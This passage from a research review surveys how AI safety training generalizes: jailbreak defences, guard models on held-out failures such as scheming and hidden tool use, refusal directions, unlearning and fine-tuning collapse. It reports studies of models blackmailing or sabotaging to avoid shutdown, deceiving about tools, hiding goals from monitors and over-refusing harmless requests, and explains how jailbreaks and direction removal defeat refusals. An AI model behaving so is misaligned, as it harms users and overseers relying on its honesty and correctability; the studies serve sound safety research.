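over all layers and over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

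The researchers compared both versions with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model. They applied jailbreaks to ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and to harmful prompts from WildGuard's test data.

| Model | Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuard | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None added | 67.8% | 47.2% | 1.9% |
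| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Consistent responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Consistent activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None added | 76.4% | 55.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Older model's responses | 6.1% | 17.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Consistent responses | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Consistent activity | 56.3% | 38.7% | 0.0% |

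Training for consistent responses nearly eliminated successful attacks on Gemini, but the model then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. With only 105 of those prompts, the rate is imprecise, but the rise is far too large to be due to chance. A model that ignored the wrapping would have answered them. The model probably refused because every wrapped example in its training data ended in a refusal, as in WildJailbreak without its benign half.

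The method could avoid this by also wrapping harmless requests, with the model's own helpful answers as targets. These contrastive benign examples would make the training match its stated aim. Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation, and expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

Training on the older model's refusals still removed most of the successful attacks, which is another reason to doubt that consistency itself was responsible for the gains. On Gemini, this training gave less protection than training on consistent responses but caused less over-refusal, while on Gemma 3 27B it gave more protection and caused more over-refusal. Much of the benefit probably came from training on around 1,000 refusals of varied jailbreaks, whichever model wrote them.

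It is harder to tell whether the training worked on new kinds of jailbreak, because the tests mixed kinds that appeared in training with kinds that did not, and the paper reports only the combined rates. But if a share *u* of the test prompts used unseen kinds, the attack success rate on those prompts can't have exceeded the combined rate divided by *u*. For Gemini on ClearHarm, that limit is about 12% if a quarter of the prompts used unseen kinds, and 58% if a twentieth did. So unless the unseen share was very small, the model must have resisted most of the unseen jailbreaks, though some of them may have been weak to begin with. The training on unfinished sentences used a similar number of examples and failed on most unseen kinds, but it covered only three endings, and Kim and colleagues reported the results for unseen kinds separately.

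Matching the internal activity caused much less over-refusal on jailbreak-like prompts but stopped far fewer attacks. A related method in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did better on Llama 3.1 8B. It trained the model so that successful jailbreaks produced internal activity like that of unsuccessful ones, and compliance with jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%. The model's general knowledge hardly changed, but knowledge tests don't measure over-refusal.

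A model can learn to respond consistently to plain and wrapped prompts while processing them differently. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on responses that did not agree with users' wrong answers. Its responses to the two kinds of prompt became more consistent, but its internal activity became less alike. The model had apparently learned to compensate for the wrapping instead of ignoring it.

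## Holding out whole kinds of failure

Corrective data about harmful requests, however they are worded, may not help with failures such as deception, where the user asks for nothing improper. Feng and colleagues built the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark to test whether guard models trained on some kinds of failure can recognize others. They also tested whether more varied training helps with failures unlike the training examples.

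### A training set with deliberate gaps

A released guard may already have trained on every known kind of failure. To test it on unseen kinds, researchers would have to discover several new ones, and developers would probably soon add those to their training data. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guards on data that left out known kinds of failure, starting from pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models in three sizes each.

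The training set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. One language model wrote responses with varying levels of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful each response actually was. The test sets cover seven kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the assistant does | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 583 |
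| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool for something the user didn't request | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Reasons in writing about a hidden goal and how to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Gives subtly harmful advice to gain power over the user | 1,499 |

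The first four sets have prompts unlike those in training. The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses.

Some of these failures are more clearly absent from the training data than others. The language model that checked the guards' training data matched 7.8% of sampled conversations to the description of controlling behaviour, 2.9% to jailbreaks, and at most 1.4% to any other failure. Most matches were probably errors, but the guards also caught controlling behaviour most often, so their training data may have partly covered it.

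### What the guards missed

A guard gives each conversation a score and flags those above a threshold, so the number of failures it catches depends on where the threshold is set. Feng and colleagues set it so that each guard flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that a guard flags. The guard based on Gemma 2 9B flagged about 373 of the 1,006 scheming conversations, for a recall of 37.1%.

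The same guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but only 46.3% of jailbreaks. It caught 2.8% of the conversations with hidden tool use, 0.6% of those with missing tools and none of those with insecure code. Flagging conversations at random would have caught about 1%, so the guard had learned almost nothing about these three failures from its training. Its average recall on the seven held-out failures was 31.3%. The paper reports a higher average, 38.8%, because it includes the unsafe conversations like those in the training data.

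A larger model did little better. The guard based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma had an average recall of 40.4%, including the familiar set.

The results for insecure code are the hardest to interpret. No training example showed that "unsafe" includes bad programming, and a person trained on the same examples might also have ignored a security flaw. The guard may have learned a reasonable concept of harmful advice that didn't extend to code. That explanation is less convincing for missing tools, where the assistant tells the user something false.

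### Separating variety from similarity

Commercial guards train on many more kinds of failure than these did, and with enough variety they might start to recognize new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues added the held-out failures to the training data one at a time and measured recall on the others. Recall often rose, but some of the failures are alike. For example, adding hidden tool use raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, perhaps only because both involve deception about tools.

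They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. If scheming is the failure to be detected, the "union" condition uses six guards, each trained on the original data plus one of the other six failures. A scheming conversation counts as caught if any of the six guards flags it. The "all-but-one" condition uses a single guard trained on the original data plus all six other failures.

If an extra failure helps only because it resembles scheming, the single guard should catch about as much as the six guards combined, since both conditions include the same similar examples. If the single guard catches more, it must have learned something from the combination that none of the six learned separately. The six guards combined caught 58.4% of the scheming conversations, and the single guard caught 81.6%. The single guard therefore caught at least 23% of all scheming conversations that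 the six narrower guards all missed.

The table gives recall for the guards based on Gemma 2 9B:

| Held-out failure | No extra failures | Best single addition | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 59.9% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 20.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 57.5% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
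| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 56.1% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety helped a great deal with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference to most of the other failures. Recall on jailbreaks was lower than for the union.

The gain for scheming was 5 to 34 percentage points across all six models. The gain for hidden tool use was 15 to 17 points in the three Gemma models, but recall rose only from 0.1% to 1.5% in the smallest Qwen model and fell in the two larger ones. Across all 42 combinations of model and failure, the single guard did better than the union in 19, worse in 22 and the same in one.

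More variety can weaken the effect of the most relevant examples. For Qwen2.5 32B, adding examples of hidden tool use alone raised recall on missing tools to 27.6%, but adding examples of all six other failures gave only 7.3%.

Scheming may have benefited most because the assistant in the test conversations writes out its hidden goal before replying, and a guard that has learned to look for bad intent in several settings can detect that. In the insecure code, the harm is a technical flaw that the assistant never mentions. If this explanation is right, the guard might do much worse on a scheming model that didn't write down its plans.

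The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six guards in the union had its own threshold and could flag 1% of safe conversations, so the union could flag up to 6% if they all flagged different ones. Allowing more false alarms generally increases recall. For the original guard, raising the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 2% increased average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%. The small losses for sycophancy and controlling behaviour could easily be due to the difference in false alarm rates.

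In another respect, the comparison favours the single guard, because it trained on more examples. For scheming, the six extra sets contain 9,229 conversations, and the largest set has 2,203. Some of the gain could therefore come from the number of examples instead of their variety. Training a guard on about 9,000 extra examples of one failure would help settle this.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone, although broader training did improve average recall on the seven held-out failures. Recall was 31.3% without extra data, 47.0% for the union of the narrower guards and 51.8% for the single guard. The narrower guards together therefore achieved about three-quarters of the improvement, probably in large part because some failures resemble each other. The improvement is useful whatever its source, but developers can't assume that the next new failure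 will resemble an old one.

Six extra kinds of failure is also a very small number. In the theoretical work on combining tasks, learners generalized only after training on enough tasks to see nearly every component. These results can't show whether a guard trained on 60 or 600 kinds of failure would start to recognize most new ones.

### Flagging the unfamiliar

Feng and colleagues instead detect unfamiliar conversations, even if the guard doesn't classify them as unsafe. They add a second score, from an out-of-distribution detector, that measures how much a conversation differs from the safe training data.

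One detector uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the words are according to a model trained on safe conversations. It works well on extreme flattery, which affects many words, but badly when a long and otherwise ordinary record of tool use contains one false statement, because averaging over all the words hides the anomaly.

Another detector uses the guard's internal activity at the end of the conversation, written as a list of numbers *h*. If *μ* is the average activity for safe training conversations and *Σ* describes how the numbers vary together, the distance from normal is

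√((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*))

This is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single measurement, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. If safe conversations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a conversation at 16 has a distance of 3.

The combined score is the guard's score plus *λ* times the detector's score. The researchers chose the largest *λ* that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they didn't need any examples of the held-out failures.

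Adding both detectors to the Gemma 2 9B guard raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. On the held-out failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall on jailbreaks rose the most, from 46.3% to 70.0%, but recall on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception stayed below 3%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a guard about 20 times as large without the detectors, which averaged 36.0%.

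The disadvantage is that the detectors can also flag harmless conversations that are unfamiliar. The 1% false alarm rate applies only to safe conversations like those in training. To test unfamiliar ones, the researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data reduced its false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. That rate is still more than seven times the intended 1%. The fix also depends on coverage, because developers have to supply examples of unfamiliar harmless inputs instead of unfamiliar failures. This should be easier, since harmless conversations are plentiful and developers can review those the detector flags. But every new language, subject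 or format could cause more false alarms until someone adds examples of it.

### Leaving out one topic of harm

Holding out a topic is an easier test for a guard than holding out a whole kind of failure, because the user is still asking for something harmful. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed four topics from WildGuard's training data and retrained a small guard. The table gives the guard's F1 score out of 100 for each topic.

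| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard did about as well on three of the topics without training on them. The disinformation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because WildGuard's data has another category for misinformation that causes material harm, and that category apparently remained in the training set.

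Copyright may be an exception because a request for the text of a book looks much the same whether or not the book is still under copyright. As with insecure code, the problem can't be seen from the words alone. The attack success rate on copyright requests was also fairly high after training on the WildJailbreak dataset.

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a chat model. They trained a version of Mistral 7B that could already follow instructions but had no deliberate safety training, using 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many categories of harm, only harassment, or only illegal acts. They filtered the harassment data to remove examples that also concerned weapons, and the illegal-acts data to remove examples that also concerned misinformation.

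A larger model wrote the safe responses by following one of four constitutions, which are written sets of principles. Three were based on ethical theories, and the fourth described an assistant that defers to humans. The table shows the rate of harmful responses to HarmBench requests, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Safety examples | Chemical and biological requests | Misinformation requests | All requests |
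|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Harassment only | 39.3% (held out) | 26.7% | 24.8% |
| Illegal acts only | 9.0% | 20.5% (held out) | 13.1% |
| Many categories | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.6% |

Training on one category removed more than half of the harmful responses in the held-out category, which suggests the model learned more than how to recognize the topics it had trained on. But variety still mattered when the number of examples was the same. The model trained on many categories gave about a quarter as many harmful responses to chemical and biological requests as the one trained only on harassment. The earlier studies of small safety datasets did not include this controlled comparison.

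The choice of category mattered too. Training on illegal acts alone worked almost as well overall as training on many categories, probably because illegal acts are varied and overlap with other harms.

The training responses also affected how well the training generalized. Models trained on the same harassment prompts gave harmful responses to 9.3% of misinformation requests when the training responses followed a constitution based on virtue ethics, and to 51.9% when they followed the one based on deference to humans. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a constitution works best when it brings out a coherent character that the model already learned in pretraining. These figures measure only harmful responses, so some of the improvement could reflect a general increase in caution.

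Developers are more likely to cover a topic thinly than to leave it out. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, studied thin coverage with three open models whose built-in safety training had been undone. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard preference training, the models responded harmfully to 29.7% of prompts in those categories and 16.5% in the others.

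They then trained on the same data in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones, and updated the reference model after each stage. The rates fell to 7.5% for the thinly covered categories and 4.4% for the rest. The fall was larger in percentage points where coverage was thin, but both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the relative gap changed little. Some of that gap may exist because the thinly covered categories are harder regardless of how many examples the models see.

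### From guards to the model's own behaviour

A guard's failure to detect a lie doesn't show whether a chat model will lie. Two studies by AI companies directly tested whether training a chat model to behave well in one setting also changes how it behaves in others.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. The examples came from many fields and made up only 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training instead, it did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on three.

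When they limited the special examples to health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. A model trained without any of the health or science examples also improved on health evaluations. Good behaviour evidently spread across subjects, but the health examples rewarded truthfulness, so the tests of deception covered a new subject and setting but not an entirely new kind of failure.

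*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding out the failure itself. Anthropic's tests put a model in a fictional workplace where it could pursue its assigned goal, or avoid being shut down, through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, with about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), lowered it to about 1%.

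In a dataset much less similar to the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the misbehaviour rate to about the same level as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The quality of the responses was again essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it, the rate was 19%.

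This is encouraging evidence that a model can apply principles from one kind of situation to another. It also suggests that ordinary conversations about ethics may provide some of the same benefit as the earlier proposal to train directly on scenarios in which a model could escape control or gain power. However, Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through extensive safety training, so the advice data may have extended principles it had already learned. The advice also covered users tempted to break rules or avoid oversight, and the test put the model in a related situation.

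Variety in format also helped. Almost all the reinforcement learning for harmlessness in Claude 4 had used chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to these conversations and varied the instructions that came before them. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them, but training on these conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the workplace tests.

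Training on near-copies of a test can also make the test less informative. This training made misbehaviour less frequent in the workplace scenarios but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

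## What models' internal representations show

Tests on unseen inputs show whether a model refuses but not always why. Some researchers have therefore examined models' internal representations to see whether safety training leaves a model with one concept of harm, several, or patterns tied to the training examples.

### Activations and the refusal direction

While a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If a concept consistently shifts these points in the same direction, that is the concept's direction.

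The simplest way to find a direction is to compare two sets of prompts:

direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

Suppose a model represents each prompt with only two numbers, which average (6, 3) for harmful prompts and (2, 3) for harmless ones. The direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two sets. Adding the direction to a harmless prompt at (2, 3) moves it to (6, 3), the average for harmful prompts. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero for every prompt and leaves the second unchanged.

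In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from Qwen 7B raised attack success on direct HarmBench requests from 7.0% to 79.2%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

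A model can have a single refusal direction without having a single concept of harm. The bookshop's model could have a separate rule for each of 500 novels, with every rule triggering the same polite refusal. Researchers would find one refusal direction in that model too, although its knowledge of spoilers would consist only of those 500 rules.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, criminal requests and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds were more like each other than like the other kinds. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both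 harmful and harmless prompts. The directions therefore seem to control how readily a model refuses rather than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

Recognizing harm may be a separate step from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal in the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful, which agrees with the findings in *HARC*.

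### Effects that cross categories of harm

If each kind of harm had its own mechanism, a change based on one kind should have little effect on the others. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that read both images and text. Such models often comply with a plainly harmful request once it comes with an image. The researchers estimated a "jailbreak direction" by subtracting the average activations for harmful requests that a model refused from the average for those it answered. Their defence measures how an image changes the activations and removes the part of the change that lies along this direction.

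They estimated a direction from each of five categories of harm and tested it only on the other four. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Category tested | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with a direction from another category |
|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7% | 3.8–6.4% |
| Financial harm | 90.7% | 19.8–25.4% |
| Privacy violations | 85.3% | 10.9–13.8% |
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 7.6–10.6% |
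| Violence | 92.0% | 13.0–15.2% |

Directions from a single category worked almost as well as the general direction used in the rest of the study. Removing a random direction barely changed attack success on the whole dataset, which fell from 84.9% to 84.2%. When the researchers added the jailbreak direction to the model's activations on requests it had refused, the model answered 68% to 80% of them.

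This is good evidence that a common mechanism separates refusing from complying. It is weaker evidence for a common notion of harm, because both groups of prompts used to find the direction were harmful. Wei, Li and colleagues argue that when the model answers a harmful request, it recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. In their plots, these requests were clearly separate from harmless ones. They also found safety warnings in many harmful answers, but they searched for phrases as general as "please note that", which appear in many kinds of answers.

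The requests also stated the harm openly, which made it easy to recognize. With the defence in place, attacks succeeded 35.3% of the time when the text was vague and the image carried the harmful meaning, compared with 12.4% for explicit requests. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and the newer Qwen3-VL 8B complied with only 2.4% of the explicit requests even without the defence.

Training a model to behave badly in one category also affects its behaviour in others. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) rewarded two models for complying with eight harmful requests from a single category. Across 16 test categories, the models' responses averaged about 4.6 for harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, and were only slightly more harmful in the category used for training. The main exception was training on privacy violations, which spread less to other categories. This is the reverse of the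 earlier finding that one refusal can restore safe behaviour on many topics.

The training may have taught the models to comply with everything, which is a simpler explanation than damage to a general notion of harm. Versions trained the same way on 64 varied requests still judged harmful requests to be against policy about as firmly as the original models did. They also became more willing to go along with requests they couldn't fulfil. When asked about things that don't exist, Llama 3.1 8B made up an answer 97.0% of the time, up from 16.0%.

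Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, by contrast, badly damaged the models' judgments of harm. Kabir and Tiganj expected a model with intact judgment to respond better to a reminder to consider safety. The reminder cut the reward-trained Qwen model's harm score from 5.0 to 1.0, but the fine-tuned Qwen model's score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. The two Llama models' scores, however, fell about equally, from 5.0 to 2.7 and from 4.9 to 2.5, so intact judgment did not reliably make a model easier to correct.

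Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for what different types of harm share in the model's parameters instead of its activations. They set to zero the parameters that supported harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks. Zeroing about 0.001% of the parameters or less, at most 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, was enough to reduce harmful answers. Zeroing parameters found using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that combined the two categories being compared.

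The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so writing harmful answers and understanding harm seem to depend on largely different parameters. The models also refused more harmless requests, such as ordinary questions about finance. But harmful answers remained rare even when the researchers prevented the models from refusing, so increased caution was not the only reason they were rare.

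Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data, such as poor medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing parameters linked to one kind of bad advice often reduced the broad effects of training on another kind, but removing the parameters for harmful answers did not. Each of these two types of failure apparently relied on its own set of shared parameters. This may help explain why guards trained on harmful requests missed so many other failures.

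### Unlearning harmful responses

If harmful answers to different questions have something in common, developers could make models less likely to produce any of them. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 1,000 ordinary conversations and 100 harmful questions, chosen at random from 200 in HarmBench. They then tested the models on the other 100 questions using jailbreaks, which the training data did not contain.

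All the methods in the table used the same training questions. Supervised fine-tuning only taught the model to refuse. The other methods also used a harmful answer to each question, to make the model less able or less likely to produce it. "Circuit Breaker" changes the activations that harmful answers produce, and "Safe Unlearning" directly lowers the answers' probability. The column for automated attacks shows the average of three attack methods that adapt their prompts.

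| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks | Automated attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 25.0% | 67.8% | 81.3% | 4.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.0% | 54.3% | 71.7% | 4.4% |
| DPO, mild setting | 0% | 24.1% | 41.3% | 8.8% |
| DPO, strong setting | 0% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 35.6% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
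| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning gave little protection against jailbreaks, while the strongest methods stopped nearly all of them. Results were similar on Mistral 7B, where Safe Unlearning reduced the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 74.2% to 1.7%, and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 27.3%.

Greater caution may explain some of this, since two of the methods made Llama refuse about a third of the harmless requests in XSTest. It can't explain the Circuit Breaker result, because that method hardly increased over-refusal. Supervised fine-tuning did not use the harmful answers, so the comparison reflects a difference in data as well as in training objective. But the two versions of DPO used the same data, and automated attacks succeeded 41.3% of the time against one and 5.3% against the other.

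Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain the results by comparing how Llama represents questions and answers. Direct harmful questions form a cluster in its activations, so a model trained to refuse some of them can learn to refuse others. A jailbreak moves the question to a different cluster, where the refusals may not apply. Harmful answers form their own cluster whatever the topic, so making some of them unlikely also makes nearby ones less likely, however the user disguised the question. *TRACE* relies on a similar idea when it trains on single messages to protect whole conversations.

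Safe Unlearning raised the perplexity of unseen harmful answers to the test questions from 1.7 to about 589,000, while supervised fine-tuning left it at 1.7. The unlearned model still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on related topics, such as how a city's water supply works, so it had not simply lost knowledge of the subjects.

Harmful answers to quite different questions had some superficial similarities, including the same cheerful openings and some of the same steps, such as using a false identity. The model became unlikely to use those openings for harmful questions but still used them for harmless ones. This could be a form of lookup that works on answers instead of questions, which would be useful even if the model had no deeper concept of harm.

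The test was also less demanding than the paper's title suggests. The researchers split the questions at random instead of holding out whole topics, such as weapons, so the two halves probably covered many of the same topics. When they tried a broader set of 16 risk categories, failures were concentrated in subtle harms, such as discrimination, and in requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. Persuasive misinformation was also difficult, because it can be written in so many ways and has no common set of steps to unlearn.

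### How jailbreaks escape safety training

It is hard to know what a model could have learned from real training data. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, and a model couldn't judge safety from either part alone. The researchers compare this to ordinary requests, where asking how to design a bomb is harmful, but asking how to design a cycle or asking for the history of bombs is harmless.

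After the models had learned the tasks, the researchers trained them to give a fixed null response to unsafe combinations, which stood for a refusal. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning. To see whether a model separated the two kinds of input, they calculated for each one

distance from the average unsafe input − distance from the average safe input

This is positive for an input closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average.

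All three methods separated safe inputs from unsafe ones, and DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised fine-tuning did. The weight changes from training affected unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones. The researchers also found separate clusters in safety-trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, so the result was not limited to the artificial language.

They then built artificial jailbreaks. Some asked for a safe task and an unsafe one together, as in attacks that exploit competing objectives. Others used a task symbol that was missing from the safety data, although that data included another symbol with the same function. The model had already learned what both symbols did, so it could have refused the omitted symbol too, but this attack was among the more effective ones. With one version of DPO, the jailbreaks' success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%.

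Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, and the changes from safety training barely affected them. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wei, Li and colleagues that harmful requests that models answered looked different from both refused and harmless ones. But the requests in that study stated the harm in plain words, whereas many of the artificial jailbreaks changed the part of the input that safety training had used.

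The measures differ as well. Suppose the safe average is at (0, 0), the unsafe average is at (10, 0) and a jailbreak is at (2, 8). The jailbreak is 11.3 from the unsafe average and 8.2 from the safe one, so its score is positive, like a safe input's, even though it is far from both. A jailbreak can therefore look safe on this measure and still carry a signal of harm that the measure does not capture.

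These studies support the partial-concept account better than either extreme. A model can represent many harms in similar ways, which explains why training on a few topics affects others. But refusal depends on the input activating that representation, and an unfamiliar disguise can prevent this. Broader training data can teach the model to recognize more disguises, one at a time. A training objective that acts on the harmful answer may reduce the number of disguises the data must cover, because many disguises lead to the same answer.

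Orgad and colleagues found a sign of this difference in successive versions of Olmo 3. In the version produced by supervised fine-tuning, they could separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities mostly by triggering refusal. In the versions from preference training onward, removing a few parameters weakened harmful answers even when the model couldn't refuse. Preference training came later and used different data, so the training objective may not be the only cause.

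### Whether safety stays tied to its examples

If a model learns a fully general notion of harm, that notion should be equally durable whichever examples taught it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety weakens more when a model later trains on data that resembles its safety data. The researchers trained plain Llama 2 models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on four tasks, two of which used data known to damage safety. For each task, they had selected the safety examples whose activations were either most or least similar to those of the task's data.

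Models with similar safety data gave more harmful responses after later fine-tuning in 15 of 16 comparisons. The paper reports a difference of up to 10.33 percentage points, although its results include one of 11.66. Some of the differences existed before the later fine-tuning. The table shows how much more often the models with similar safety data responded harmfully, in percentage points averaged over the four tasks.

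| Model | Safety examples | Gap before later fine-tuning | Gap after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

Later fine-tuning widened the gap by about two to three points in three cases and narrowed it slightly in the fourth. With the larger model, most of the final gap existed before this fine-tuning. Similarity therefore probably does affect durability, but the effect is small, and much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

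The number of safety examples mattered more. When the 7-billion-parameter model started with 1,000 safety examples and then trained on summarizing conversations, it responded harmfully 48% to 55% of the time. The rate was 36% to 39% with 5,000 safety examples and 30% with the full set of about 7,800.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that later training data similar to the safety data activates the same internal pathways, so training on it overwrites the parts of the model that store safe behaviour. When they fine-tuned on harmful answers, the model with similar safety data became unsafe slightly faster, with 83.3% of its responses harmful after 15 steps, compared with 78.0% for the model with dissimilar data. If this explanation is right, at least some of what a model learns from safety training remains tied to the training examples. But examples chosen for their similarity to one task may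 also be less varied, and the experiment doesn't separate variety from similarity.

### What probing and steering cannot establish

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that separates the classes, but the model may not use that information, and it may not be what the researchers meant to detect. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful prompts from collections of harmful requests and their harmless ones from a general instruction dataset, so the two sets probably differed in subject and style as well as harm. A probe trained on such prompts can learn to rely on subject or style instead of harm, just as a chat model can.

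Steering, or adding or removing a direction in a model's activations, is stronger evidence because it changes what the model does. Controls with random directions, such as those of Wei, Li and colleagues, show that the effect isn't due to disturbance alone. But steering can produce activations that ordinary prompts never do. It also hides differences between mechanisms. For example, Joad and colleagues got nearly the same behaviour from 11 distinct directions.

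Removing part of a model has a similar limitation. Orgad and colleagues' experiments show that the parameters are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those parameters left doesn't work at all. Comparing activations before and after training provides even weaker evidence. Kabir and Tiganj warn that such comparisons alone can't establish whether a model's safety representations survived.

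None of these methods shows whether a direction for harm came from pretraining, safety training or both, or how many corrective examples it took to form. Researchers could learn more by measuring how strong the signal of harm is inside the model when a request uses a new disguise, before training the model on corrective examples of that disguise on one topic. If the signal is already strong, the protection should spread to other topics.

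## Released models and deployed defences

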